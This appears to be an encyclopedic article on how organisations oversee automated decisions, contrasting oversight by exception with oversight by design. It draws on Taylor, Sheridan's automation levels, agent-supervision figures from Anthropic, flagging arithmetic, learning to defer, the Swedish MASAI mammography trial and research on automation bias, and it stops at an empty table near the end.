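# Human oversight by exception and by design in highly automated organisations

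## What oversight by exception and oversight by design mean

Human oversight of automation is the work people do to stay in charge of decisions that software makes or carries out. Engineers studied it decades ago in steelworks, aircraft and undersea robots, and management writers had written about a version of it in factories before that. It matters most in highly automated organisations, where software makes or carries out most routine decisions and people see only a small share of them.

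People can keep control of a highly automated organisation in three ways. Under *case-by-case approval*, a person must approve every decision or action before it takes effect. Under *oversight by exception*, the system acts by itself and a person reviews only flagged decisions. A flag is any signal that sends a decision to a person, who can let it stand or override it by replacing it with another. Under *oversight by design*, people set, test and revise the rules and limits that bind the system, but do not judge single decisions. A limit is stricter than an instruction, which the system might not follow. For example, software is under a limit if it has no technical means of sending more than a fixed sum, but not if it has only been told to take care with large payments.

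In both approval and oversight by exception, a reviewer judges whether individual decisions are right; the two differ only in how many decisions the reviewer sees. Oversight by design applies to the system that makes the decisions. One such system is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little direction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes an agent's authority as four sets: the data it may reach, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Someone who defines those sets governs every decision the agent will make, even if they never review one.

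In a hypothetical example with round figures, an insurer's software decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 0.5% of them, or 50, wrong. If a person needs five minutes to review each claim, reviewing all of them takes about 833 hours a day. That requires some 104 full-time reviewers working eight hours each, not counting breaks or holidays. They would read 199 correct decisions for each wrong one, and the insurer would pay for nearly 17 hours of reading per error, even if reviewers caught every error. Whether that is too much depends on how serious an error is. It may be reasonable when the error could be a wrongly rejected cancer treatment, but it is absurd for claims about cracked windscreens.

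Suppose the insurer employs one reviewer instead. That person can check 96 claims a day, just under 1% of the total, and will see a wrong one about every second day if the claims arrive at random. Oversight by exception is meant to improve on that rate by sending the reviewer the 96 claims that most need review. Its labour grows with the number of flags, while the labour of oversight by design grows with the number of rules and how often they need changing, and hardly at all with the number of claims. If business doubles, approving every claim takes 208 reviewers, but the rule writers still have one rulebook.

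In practice, organisations mix the two forms. Oversight by exception always requires some design, because someone must decide which claims to flag before any reach the reviewer.

### From Taylor's assistant to the computer

Managers were writing about the insurer's problem more than a century ago. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor named the usual remedy the "exception principle". In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1911) described the head of a big company "fairly swamped" by letters and reports, who initialled or stamped each one in the belief that this kept him in close touch with the business. This is case-by-case approval, or at least looks like it, because a manager can stamp a letter without taking the time to judge it.

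Taylor wanted the manager to receive only condensed summaries that compared present results with earlier ones and still covered every part of the business. An assistant would review the summaries first and point out both the especially good and the especially bad departures from past averages or from the standards. The manager could then get a full view of progress in a few minutes.

This scheme relies heavily on the assistant, who chooses what the manager sees by comparing results with the past. An error that the firm has always made is part of the average, so it doesn't stand out. If the insurer's software has underpaid a certain kind of claim since it was installed, the underpayment looks normal. Later versions of the scheme have also largely dropped Taylor's interest in good exceptions and look for problems instead.

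On the next page of *Shop Management*, Taylor said the manager should use the freed time to consider the "broader lines of policy" and to study the character and fitness of the important people below him. The exception principle therefore began as a way to free managers from stamping letters and give them time to think about the rules, which is close to oversight by design.

Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace the idea from there to machine supervision. Management writers recommended it for monitoring quality control, staff morale and financial ratios, and in the mid-1970s engineers adopted it as supervisory control, in which a machine decides and acts alone for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it. Automated subsystems replaced Taylor's subordinates, and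 the computer replaced the assistant. Dekker and Woods quote the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener, who later restated the principle as "leave the managers alone" as long as things go to plan.

In the late 1970s, a manipulator arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology let its operator exercise both kinds of oversight. The operator could store a routine for taking a nut off a bolt, in which the arm turned the nut, pulled at it, measured the resistance, and turned again if the nut still held. The operator could then start the routine with a button and take over with the control stick at any moment. The operator exercised oversight by design when writing the routine, which governed every nut the arm would remove, and oversight by exception when taking the stick to deal with a single nut. The same person did both at the same bench, but in a large organisation different people do them,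 often in different departments.

Dekker and Woods, who tested the arrangement on air traffic controllers in simulated incidents, complain that the engineering literature used the word "exception" for two different things. One is an anomaly, where the process departs from what is standard or expected. The other, for which they reserve the word "exception", is a judgement about how well those in charge of the process are handling it, or are likely to handle it. A hailstorm that triples the insurer's motor claims overnight is an anomaly, and the software may handle it well. If the software misreads photographs of hail damage, there is an exception, even in a week when the volume of claims looks ordinary. A computer can easily detect that a number has crossed a threshold, but judging whether somebody else is coping is much harder, and a person who receives a flag for an anomaly still has to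 make that judgement.

### Ten levels, and three prepositions

The best-known scale for dividing work between a person and a machine comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The usual citation is Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control undersea vehicles from a distance. The middle column below paraphrases the version in Dekker and Woods, and the right-hand column shows where the forms of oversight fall on the scale.

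| Level | What the machine does | Form of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None needed: the person does the work |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The person decides, with advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The person decides, with advice |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The person decides, with advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Case-by-case approval |
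| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Oversight by exception, with a chance to stop the action |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Oversight by exception, if the person reads only flagged reports |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Spot checks |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Oversight by exception, with the machine doing the flagging |
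| 10 | Acts, and ignores the person | No oversight of single decisions |

The important step is from level 5, where the system acts only after a person agrees, to level 6, where it acts unless a person objects. With 10,000 claims a day, nearly all decisions at level 6 would take effect without anyone responding to them.

An organisation can operate at several levels of the scale at once. If the insurer holds flagged claims until a clerk approves them and pays the rest immediately, the flagged claims are at level 5 and the others are somewhere between levels 8 and 10. This is oversight by exception because the claims are sorted between levels. Dekker and Woods point to a related gap in the scale, which does not specify how the supervisor should decide when to step in and when to back off.

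Oversight by design has no level of its own, because the scale describes who does what in a single decision. The people who set the rules choose the level for each class of decision. They might put windscreen claims at level 8, total losses at level 5 and accusations of fraud at level 4, then move windscreen claims back to level 5 after a bad month. At level 10 their rules are the only human control left. The scale gives the same rating to a level 10 system with well-tested limits and one with none, which is a serious shortcoming when using it to judge whether people are in charge.

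Much writing on AI uses three labels instead of the ten levels. A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until that person does, which corresponds to level 5 and below. A person is "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene, roughly levels 6 to 9. "Over the loop" is the least settled label, but it fits the people who set the goals, rules and limits, and so corresponds to oversight by design. People use these labels loosely, and a company may advertise a "human in the loop" when a clerk sees one claim in a hundred. A quick test is whether a claim waits when the person is absent. If it does, the person is in the loop, and if the insurer pays it anyway, the person is at most on the loop.

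### A company that cannot read its own output

The AI company Anthropic has measured a pressure much like the insurer's among its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Anthropic makes and sells these agents, so it has an interest in how heavily used they appear. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, Anthropic released only aggregate figures, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results.

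The ratio also depends on the counting method, which the same summary sets out. Agent hours cover sessions that employees started, including the time the model spends generating text and using tools but excluding waits of more than thirty minutes. Where an agent hands parts of its task to subagents, the researchers added up the hours of each, so ten subagents running side by side for an hour count as ten hours. Employee hours are headcount times 40 a week. On this measure, the research organisation alone stood at 19 to one. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, adds that the six-to-one figure leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them; with those included, agents had already overtaken people in March. These ratios indicate how much activity each employee nominally supervises, but not how much useful work an agent does in an hour.

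Reading time is closer to the insurer's problem. The researchers estimated how long an employee would need simply to read a week's output from their own agents. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
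| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours, as Hochstein points out. The estimate assumes 0.75 words per token (the fragments of text that models write in) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so 424 hours of reading comes to about 6.4 million words per person per week. Each of Anthropic's engineers and researchers would need between ten and eleven full-time readers, whereas the insurer needs 104 reviewers for the whole firm.

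The estimate of 424 hours errs in both directions. It includes text that agents write on the way to a result, much of which doesn't need to be read. But it also assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is realistic for ordinary prose and too fast for finding mistakes in computer code. The estimate is therefore not a very useful measure of how much supervision staff should do. It is still strong evidence that they cannot be reading everything, because even if it were ten times too high, there would be a full working week of reading.

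In Claude sessions, agents also spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person's input, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, so the idle time is not necessarily a loss. A clearer difficulty is that agents raise minor and serious problems with the same urgency. One engineer in the study compared them to children, who announce an unopened juice box with the same alarm as a bleeding finger. An employee with a dozen such agents receives many flags and has no way to rank them.

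Engineers deleted or reverted code that agents had written at the same rate as code they had written by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. This doesn't show that reading agents' code is unnecessary, because engineers reverse only the mistakes they notice. If people look less closely at what agents write, it could contain more errors and still be reversed at a similar rate.

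Staff responded by putting more of their effort into managing the agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. These figures come from an automatic classifier applied to one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. It counted a chat as meta-work if it involved, for example, planning or reviewing for other agents, monitoring them, or writing down how they should work. The percentages are shares of sessions with Claude, not of the working day. They also come from a company that was changing in other ways. It tripled in size within a year, and the junior share of its technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, which raises the question of where its future supervisors will learn the work.

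Meta-work includes both kinds of oversight. Some employees built an agent to sort requests from other agents, a computerised version of Taylor's assistant. Others wrote specifications for runs involving many agents, which is closer to oversight by design. Dominguez reports that the company's standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 within a year. That is a large number for a company of its size, and most are presumably instructions in the strict sense, which an agent can fail to follow.

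## How a system chooses which decisions a person sees

Under oversight by exception, reviewers can correct only the errors that reach them, so the method for flagging claims matters at least as much as the reviewers' skill. Organisations use four methods, often in combination.

The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as sending every accusation of fraud to a person. Everyone can see in advance what the rule will flag, but it covers only the problems its writers thought of, and it goes out of date. Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, studied order processing at a large organisation, where staff routinely corrected the computer's choice of factory before the order reached it. They found that such exceptions were frequent, though people tend to think of them as rare accidents, and expected them to multiply as the organisation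 changed while its coded rules stayed the same.

Another method is to set a threshold on a measured value. The insurer might flag every claim above €5,000, or every claim with a risk score above 9 out of 10, and can adjust the threshold when the workload changes. A third method is to flag decisions in which the model's confidence, its estimate of the probability that the decision is right, falls below a set level.

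The last method is an anomaly detector, which flags claims that look unlike earlier ones. It can miss errors and flag correct decisions, because systems often handle unusual claims correctly and familiar ones wrongly. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as where to route a customer's message. They measured how far each input lay from familiar data and tried to predict errors from that distance alone. Given one wrong and one right decision, the method picked out the wrong one 54% of the time with one model and 50% with another, which is about as good as guessing.

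### The arithmetic of flagging

How well flagging works depends on three rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong decisions the system flags, the false alarm rate is the share of correct decisions it flags, and the base rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong.

The insurer's base rate is 0.5%, or 50 wrong claims in 10,000. Suppose its flag has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It catches 40 of the 50 wrong claims but also flags about 498 of the 9,950 correct ones. Reviewers receive about 538 claims a day, of which only 40 (7%) are wrong. The other ten wrong claims go through unreviewed, and the insurer won't learn of them from its reviewers, however good they are, unless it also checks some unflagged claims.

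Reviewing 538 claims takes 45 hours, so the insurer needs five or six reviewers instead of 104. But reviewers miss errors too, especially when nearly all the decisions they see are correct. If they catch 60% of the 40 wrong decisions they see, they correct 24 of the original 50 errors, and more than half remain. If they also overturn only 2% of the 498 correct decisions, they create ten new errors, which reduces the net gain from 24 to 14.

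Most of the false alarms come from the low base rate of errors, so software that makes fewer errors raises the proportion of flags that are false. If the insurer cut its errors from 50 a day to five, the same flag would still send reviewers about 504 claims, almost as many as before, and only four of them, or one in 126, would be wrong.

Lowering the threshold reduces missed errors but increases false alarms. The table below assumes that the software gives each claim a risk score, and the scores of wrong and correct claims form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The curves are spaced so that one threshold gives the 80% and 5% used above. In every row, reviewers catch 60% of the wrong claims they see.

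| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Claims flagged a day | Share of flagged claims that are wrong | Errors nobody sees | Errors corrected | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 51% | 95 | 27% | 24 | 15 | 1 |
| 2% | 67% | 232 | 14% | 17 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 80% | 538 | 7% | 10 | 24 | 5.6 |
| 20% | 95% | 2,038 | 2% | 2.5 | 28.5 | 21 |

The first reviewer is by far the most productive. The 95 highest-scoring claims that person reviews each day include about 26 wrong ones, whereas a random 95 would include one every two days. Between the last two rows, the insurer hires nearly 16 more people to correct four or five more claims a day. The real gain is probably smaller, because reviewers who find one error in 43 claims are unlikely to stay as alert as those who find one in four.

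A badly placed threshold can waste nearly all of the reviewers' time. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies surface defects in industrial products and sends any image with a confidence below 0.90 to a person. In a test on 270 images, it sent 237, including both of its errors. A threshold of 0.60 would have caught both errors with only 14 reviews. But nobody could have known this before checking the answers, and two errors are far too few to set a threshold by.

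*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure, in which the organisation first decides what share of cases its staff can review, then chooses a threshold on one set of cases and tests it on another. If no threshold meets both the accuracy requirement and the limit on reviews, the system may not run by itself. Nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. An insurer with one reviewer and a requirement to catch 80% of errors would fail this test.

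### Models that pass on what they are unsure of

*Selective prediction* means letting a model decline to answer when it is unsure. C. K. Chow published early work on the idea in 1957, for machines that read printed characters. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Chow established in 1970 that the best rule is to set a confidence threshold based on the cost of declining. If a review costs the insurer €4 and a wrong decision costs it €200, sending a claim to a reviewer who catches every error saves money when the chance of error is above 2%. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the break-even point rises to 3.3%.

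Researchers call the share of cases that the model handles alone its coverage. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and should lower the error rate among the remaining cases. How much accuracy improves for a given loss of coverage depends on the model. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), a model working on hospital records was right in only 35% of all cases. At a threshold of 0.4 it handled 23% of cases with 64% accuracy, and at 0.8 it handled 3% with 93% accuracy. At 0.95 it reached 98.6% accuracy, but it handled only 0.9% of cases and left the rest to people.

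Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, got a much better trade-off with a small language model that answered 81% of test questions correctly. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer was right. With a threshold set for 95% accuracy, the model could handle 62.1% of the questions alone. Of the answers left for people, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% overall. Reviewers would find many errors to correct, but errors were also 38 times as common as at the insurer. Nearly all the questions involved finding an answer in a given passage, which is easier to check than most office work.

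Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, such as working out from a patient's record whether a kidney injury followed a scan. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. An insurer that chose between them on accuracy alone could have to review about a third more cases.

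Unlike selective prediction, *learning to defer* compares the model's chance of being right on a case with the reviewer's, and gives the case to whichever is more likely to be right. Suppose the insurer's software is 80% confident about a hail claim and 95% confident about a whiplash claim, while the reviewer is right on 75% of hail claims and 98% of whiplash claims. Selective prediction would send the reviewer the hail claim first, because the software is less confident about it. Learning to defer would leave the hail claim to the software and send the reviewer the whiplash claim.

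*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces learning to defer to Madras and colleagues, who in 2018 modelled what happens after a system declines to answer. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag worked out how to train a system to make decisions and to hand them to a person at the same time. Their method needs training examples that include both the correct answer and the reviewer's decision, so an organisation must know how often its reviewers are wrong and on which kinds of case.

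It must also keep that knowledge up to date, but standard versions assume that a reviewer's accuracy never changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their own version, which tracks the reviewer's recent record, raised accuracy on an image-sorting task by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points when the simulated reviewers' accuracy drifted. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead estimates the reviewer's accuracy from the amount of work already done. Under both approaches, the system observes a reviewer's accuracy only on the cases it hands over, so once it stops sending work to a tired person, it cannot detect that they have recovered. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own version.

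### Confident errors and changed conditions

A confidence threshold cannot catch errors that a model makes with high confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests AI models that grade other models' answers. It counts errors made at 90% confidence or above separately, because only errors made at lower confidence are likely to reach a reviewer.

Asking a language model for a confidence score works poorly. When Alves and Vermeersch did this, the scores took only eight different values across 10,705 answers, which left few places to put a threshold. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, nearly every answer passed, and accuracy among those that passed was 82%, against 80% with no threshold. Yet the scores looked well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence roughly matched the share of correct answers. Good calibration doesn't ensure that scores are useful for choosing what to review. If the insurer's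 software reported 99.5% confidence in every claim, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would give no basis for choosing one claim over another.

Whether a decision is escalated also depends on the model. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested language models on tasks that included loan approval and content moderation, where each model could either act on its prediction or pay for a person's help. The models misjudged their own accuracy and differed substantially in how readily they escalated. A company that replaces one model with another may therefore change its reviewers' workload even if its escalation rules stay the same.

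Thresholds can also stop working when the cases change. Saeed and colleagues used familiar data to set a confidence threshold for each model that would keep errors among accepted decisions below 10%. They then changed the tasks, the mix of cases or the available options. The error rate exceeded 10% in 15 of 27 tests for the smaller of their two main models, and in 5 for the larger. On two tasks with long lists of unfamiliar options, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. When the researchers removed the correct option, both models still answered about two-thirds of the time.

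A score that combined several signs of uncertainty did better, with 5 and 3 breaches instead of 15 and 5. Both models were small, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and the larger one was clearly more robust, so the failure rates probably overstate the problem for the best current systems. Even with better systems, past cases can't show how well a threshold will work on cases unlike them. If the insurer starts covering electric scooters, for example, its software may assign high confidence to wrong decisions about them.

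Changed conditions can also cause too many flags. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes that a model in unfamiliar conditions may accept cases it should decline or decline far too many. Flagging rates can also differ between groups of customers on the same day. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) warns that a single threshold can defer requests more often in some languages than in others, so speakers of the more often deferred languages may wait longer for an answer even when the model's first choice was right.

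### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have decades of experience with flags that are mostly false alarms. Software for prescribing drugs warns doctors about allergies, interactions and unusual doses, and a doctor can override a warning by dismissing it and continuing with the prescription. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

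Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond to warnings less often as their number grows. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Acceptance also fell when reminders were repeated for the same patient.

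Doctors can override a large share of warnings without being careless, since many of the warnings deserve to be dismissed. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that clinicians had overridden about 53% of some 157,000 alerts. The researchers judged about 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. Nearly half were not, so the clinicians were dismissing useful warnings along with the useless ones. At the insurer, a perfect reviewer would let 93% of flagged claims stand, and so would a reviewer who chose that share at random. To tell the two apart, the insurer would have to check the claims again.

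### The Swedish mammography trial

Flagging succeeded in the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), where fewer than one in a hundred of the women had cancer, a base rate almost as low as the insurer's. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every scan, a heavy burden where radiologists are scarce. The trial tested whether an AI risk score could determine which scans needed the second reader.

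Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe a trial in which software randomly assigned women at four screening sites to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The system also put an extra flag on roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists were told to recall the women with flagged scans for further tests unless the flag was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists could see the risk scores, and on scans scoring 8 or more they could turn on marks around suspicious areas after a first look without them.

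Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the results for about 106,000 women:

| | AI-supported group | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase.

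Interval cancers are a better measure of what screening missed. Doctors diagnose them after a clear scan and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 and 93 and presents them as fewer missed cancers. The count was lower, but the data don't establish that AI support caused a reduction, because they are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. This range meets the trial's requirement to rule out an increase of more than 20%. Screening also detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI-supported group and 73.8% in the control group, a difference that is unlikely to be due to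 chance.

The flag's accuracy was unexceptional. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, researchers applied an AI system with the same 1-to-10 scale to old scans. The system gave a score of 10 to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 40.0% of the interval cancers and 9.1% of the scans from women with a negative result. Across all the cancers in that sample, its hit rate was 80%, the same as the insurer's flag, but its false alarm rate was nearly twice as high. Most of the flagged scans in Sweden were also false alarms. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI-supported group, 2,875 had scans with a score of 10, and screening detected cancer in 208 (7%) of them. The insurer's reviewers find errors in the same share of their flagged claims.

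The MASAI trial succeeded with such a flag largely because a radiologist still read every unflagged scan. Of the first 244 cancers radiologists found, 36 were in scans scored 1 to 9, and all 36 would have been missed if the software had cleared those scans by itself. In the insurer's scheme, nobody looks at an unflagged claim, whereas MASAI kept case-by-case approval and used the flag only to decide which scans got extra attention.

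The people reading the scans also mattered. Most of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and they freely rejected the system's suggestions. They recalled only 39% of the women even among scans with the extra flag. Lång and colleagues showed them the scores hoping they would look harder at risky scans and recall fewer women with low scores. Of the women whose scans had the extra flag, 28% turned out to have cancer, so the flag also gave the radiologists a way to rank the alarms, which Anthropic's employees lacked with their agents. Lång and colleagues caution that radiologists could come to rely too much on the system.

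Because the radiologists received risk scores and image marks together, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from sorting the scans and how much from marking suspicious areas. It also used one AI product and one reading centre, so other programmes may get different results.

To copy the Swedish design, the insurer would need people to read all 10,000 claims. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour. If a claims reviewer could work at that pace, reading every claim once would take 200 hours a day, or 25 full-time reviewers, not counting second readings of the flagged claims.

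## Why reviewers miss errors when the machine is usually right

In the flagging calculation, the insurer's reviewers were assumed to catch 60% of the wrong claims they see. Real reviewers may catch fewer, even if they know insurance well, because four known effects lead competent people to miss errors in front of them. *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its failures warrant because it usually works. *Automation bias* is following a machine's advice, or treating the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well, despite other available evidence. The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in what people detect the longer they keep watch, and the *low-prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss things because they are rare. Much of this occurs in people who have only just started work, so rest would not cure it, although people often call it all fatigue.

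### Complacency and automation bias

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked 40 people to fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to detect the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

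After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability noticed substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Some of the constant routines performed poorly, which suggests that people check less when a machine is predictable, even if it isn't good. When participants had no other task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. A clerk who only checks claims should therefore be less prone to complacency than one who also answers the telephone.

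Forty people is a small sample, but the finding has lasted. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) counts both complacency and the influence of changing reliability among the benchmark results that a theory has to explain. It is less clear what goes on in the supervisor's mind. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* predicted that people's minds would wander more when automation was more reliable, but found no such link. The study tested only 16 people, too few to rule out a modest one.

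In *Automation*, Skitka describes the standard experiment on automation bias, in which 80 students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed a point on the map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions six times.

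| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the 6 events the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | No instructions given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events (errors of omission), while students without it missed 3%. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions (errors of commission), although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. They still did better overall, because the aid helped them with about 11 ordinary events and led them to get about six others wrong. Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are, since an insurer would accept it if they were misfiled letters but not if they were rejected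 cancer treatments.

The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, and the students who used it scored 88.7. They would have done almost as well by obeying it every time without looking at a gauge. They made errors by following the aid even though they underestimated it, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

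Professionals do the same. Aviation Today (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots on a simulated flight received a false warning of an engine fire. Researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. Virtually all of them shut down an engine, though they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend on where people direct their attention. If someone stops looking at the gauges and misses a problem the aid didn't announce, the miss could be called either complacency or automation bias. Someone who follows wrong advice may even have looked at the gauge that contradicts it, but given the reading too little weight or failed to take it in. The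 review found both effects in experts as well as beginners.

### Long watches and rare errors

People also miss things when no machine is advising them. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long an airborne radar operator could usefully stay on watch. In his test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, people watched a pointer move round a plain white dial one step a second and reported when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or on 1% of its movements, which is twice the insurer's rate of wrong claims.

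Mackworth's observers detected fewer signals after the first half hour of a two-hour session, and detection stayed low for the rest of it. People who took a 30-minute break after their first half hour recovered fully. Warning observers to expect more signals at a certain time made no difference. They had no automation to rely on, so their decline was not due to complacency. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* makes the same distinction for pilots, who can lose vigilance over time and can also trust a system too much because it almost never fails.

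Researchers have argued since the 1960s about why reviewers catch fewer errors as they tire. A tired reviewer may lose *sensitivity*, the ability to tell wrong claims from correct ones, or adopt a stricter *criterion*, requiring stronger evidence before calling a claim wrong. The false alarm rate, the share of correct claims the reviewer overturns, distinguishes the two. Suppose an insurance reviewer starts the day catching 60% of wrong claims and overturning 2% of correct ones. If the reviewer later catches 50% and overturns 1%, sensitivity has hardly changed and the reviewer has only become more reluctant to object. If the reviewer catches 50% but still overturns 2%, sensitivity has fallen.

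Reluctance to overrule the machine can be harmless. With the insurer's 538 flagged claims, the stricter reviewer corrects 20 errors instead of 24 but creates 5 instead of 10, so the net gain rises from 14 to 15. A reviewer who has lost sensitivity also corrects 20 but still creates 10, so the net gain falls to 10.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces this argument through 75 years of experiments. Two teams published opposite conclusions in 1963, and by the late 1970s many specialists thought that a stricter criterion for reporting a signal explained most of the decline in detections. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions then found that sensitivity usually fell too. Klein and Feltmate are cautious about that finding because observers make so few false alarms that sensitivity is hard to measure. Also, someone who stops watching for a few minutes makes fewer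 detections and fewer false alarms, which can look like a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity at once.

The low-prevalence effect can occur without a machine or a long watch. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Unlike Mackworth's skipping pointer, these targets didn't vanish after a second. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, someone screening images can look at each one for as long as they like.

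Experience does not protect people from the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, American airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. One cause may be habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who nearly always answer "nothing there" start to give that answer faster, sometimes before they have found the target. Another cause may be inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rarer targets.

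Nearly all of this research uses images, and a claim file is mostly text, so the insurer can't borrow the percentages. It could look for the pattern in its own records, provided it knew which claims were wrong:

| Effect | When the insurer's reviewers would miss more errors |
|---|---|
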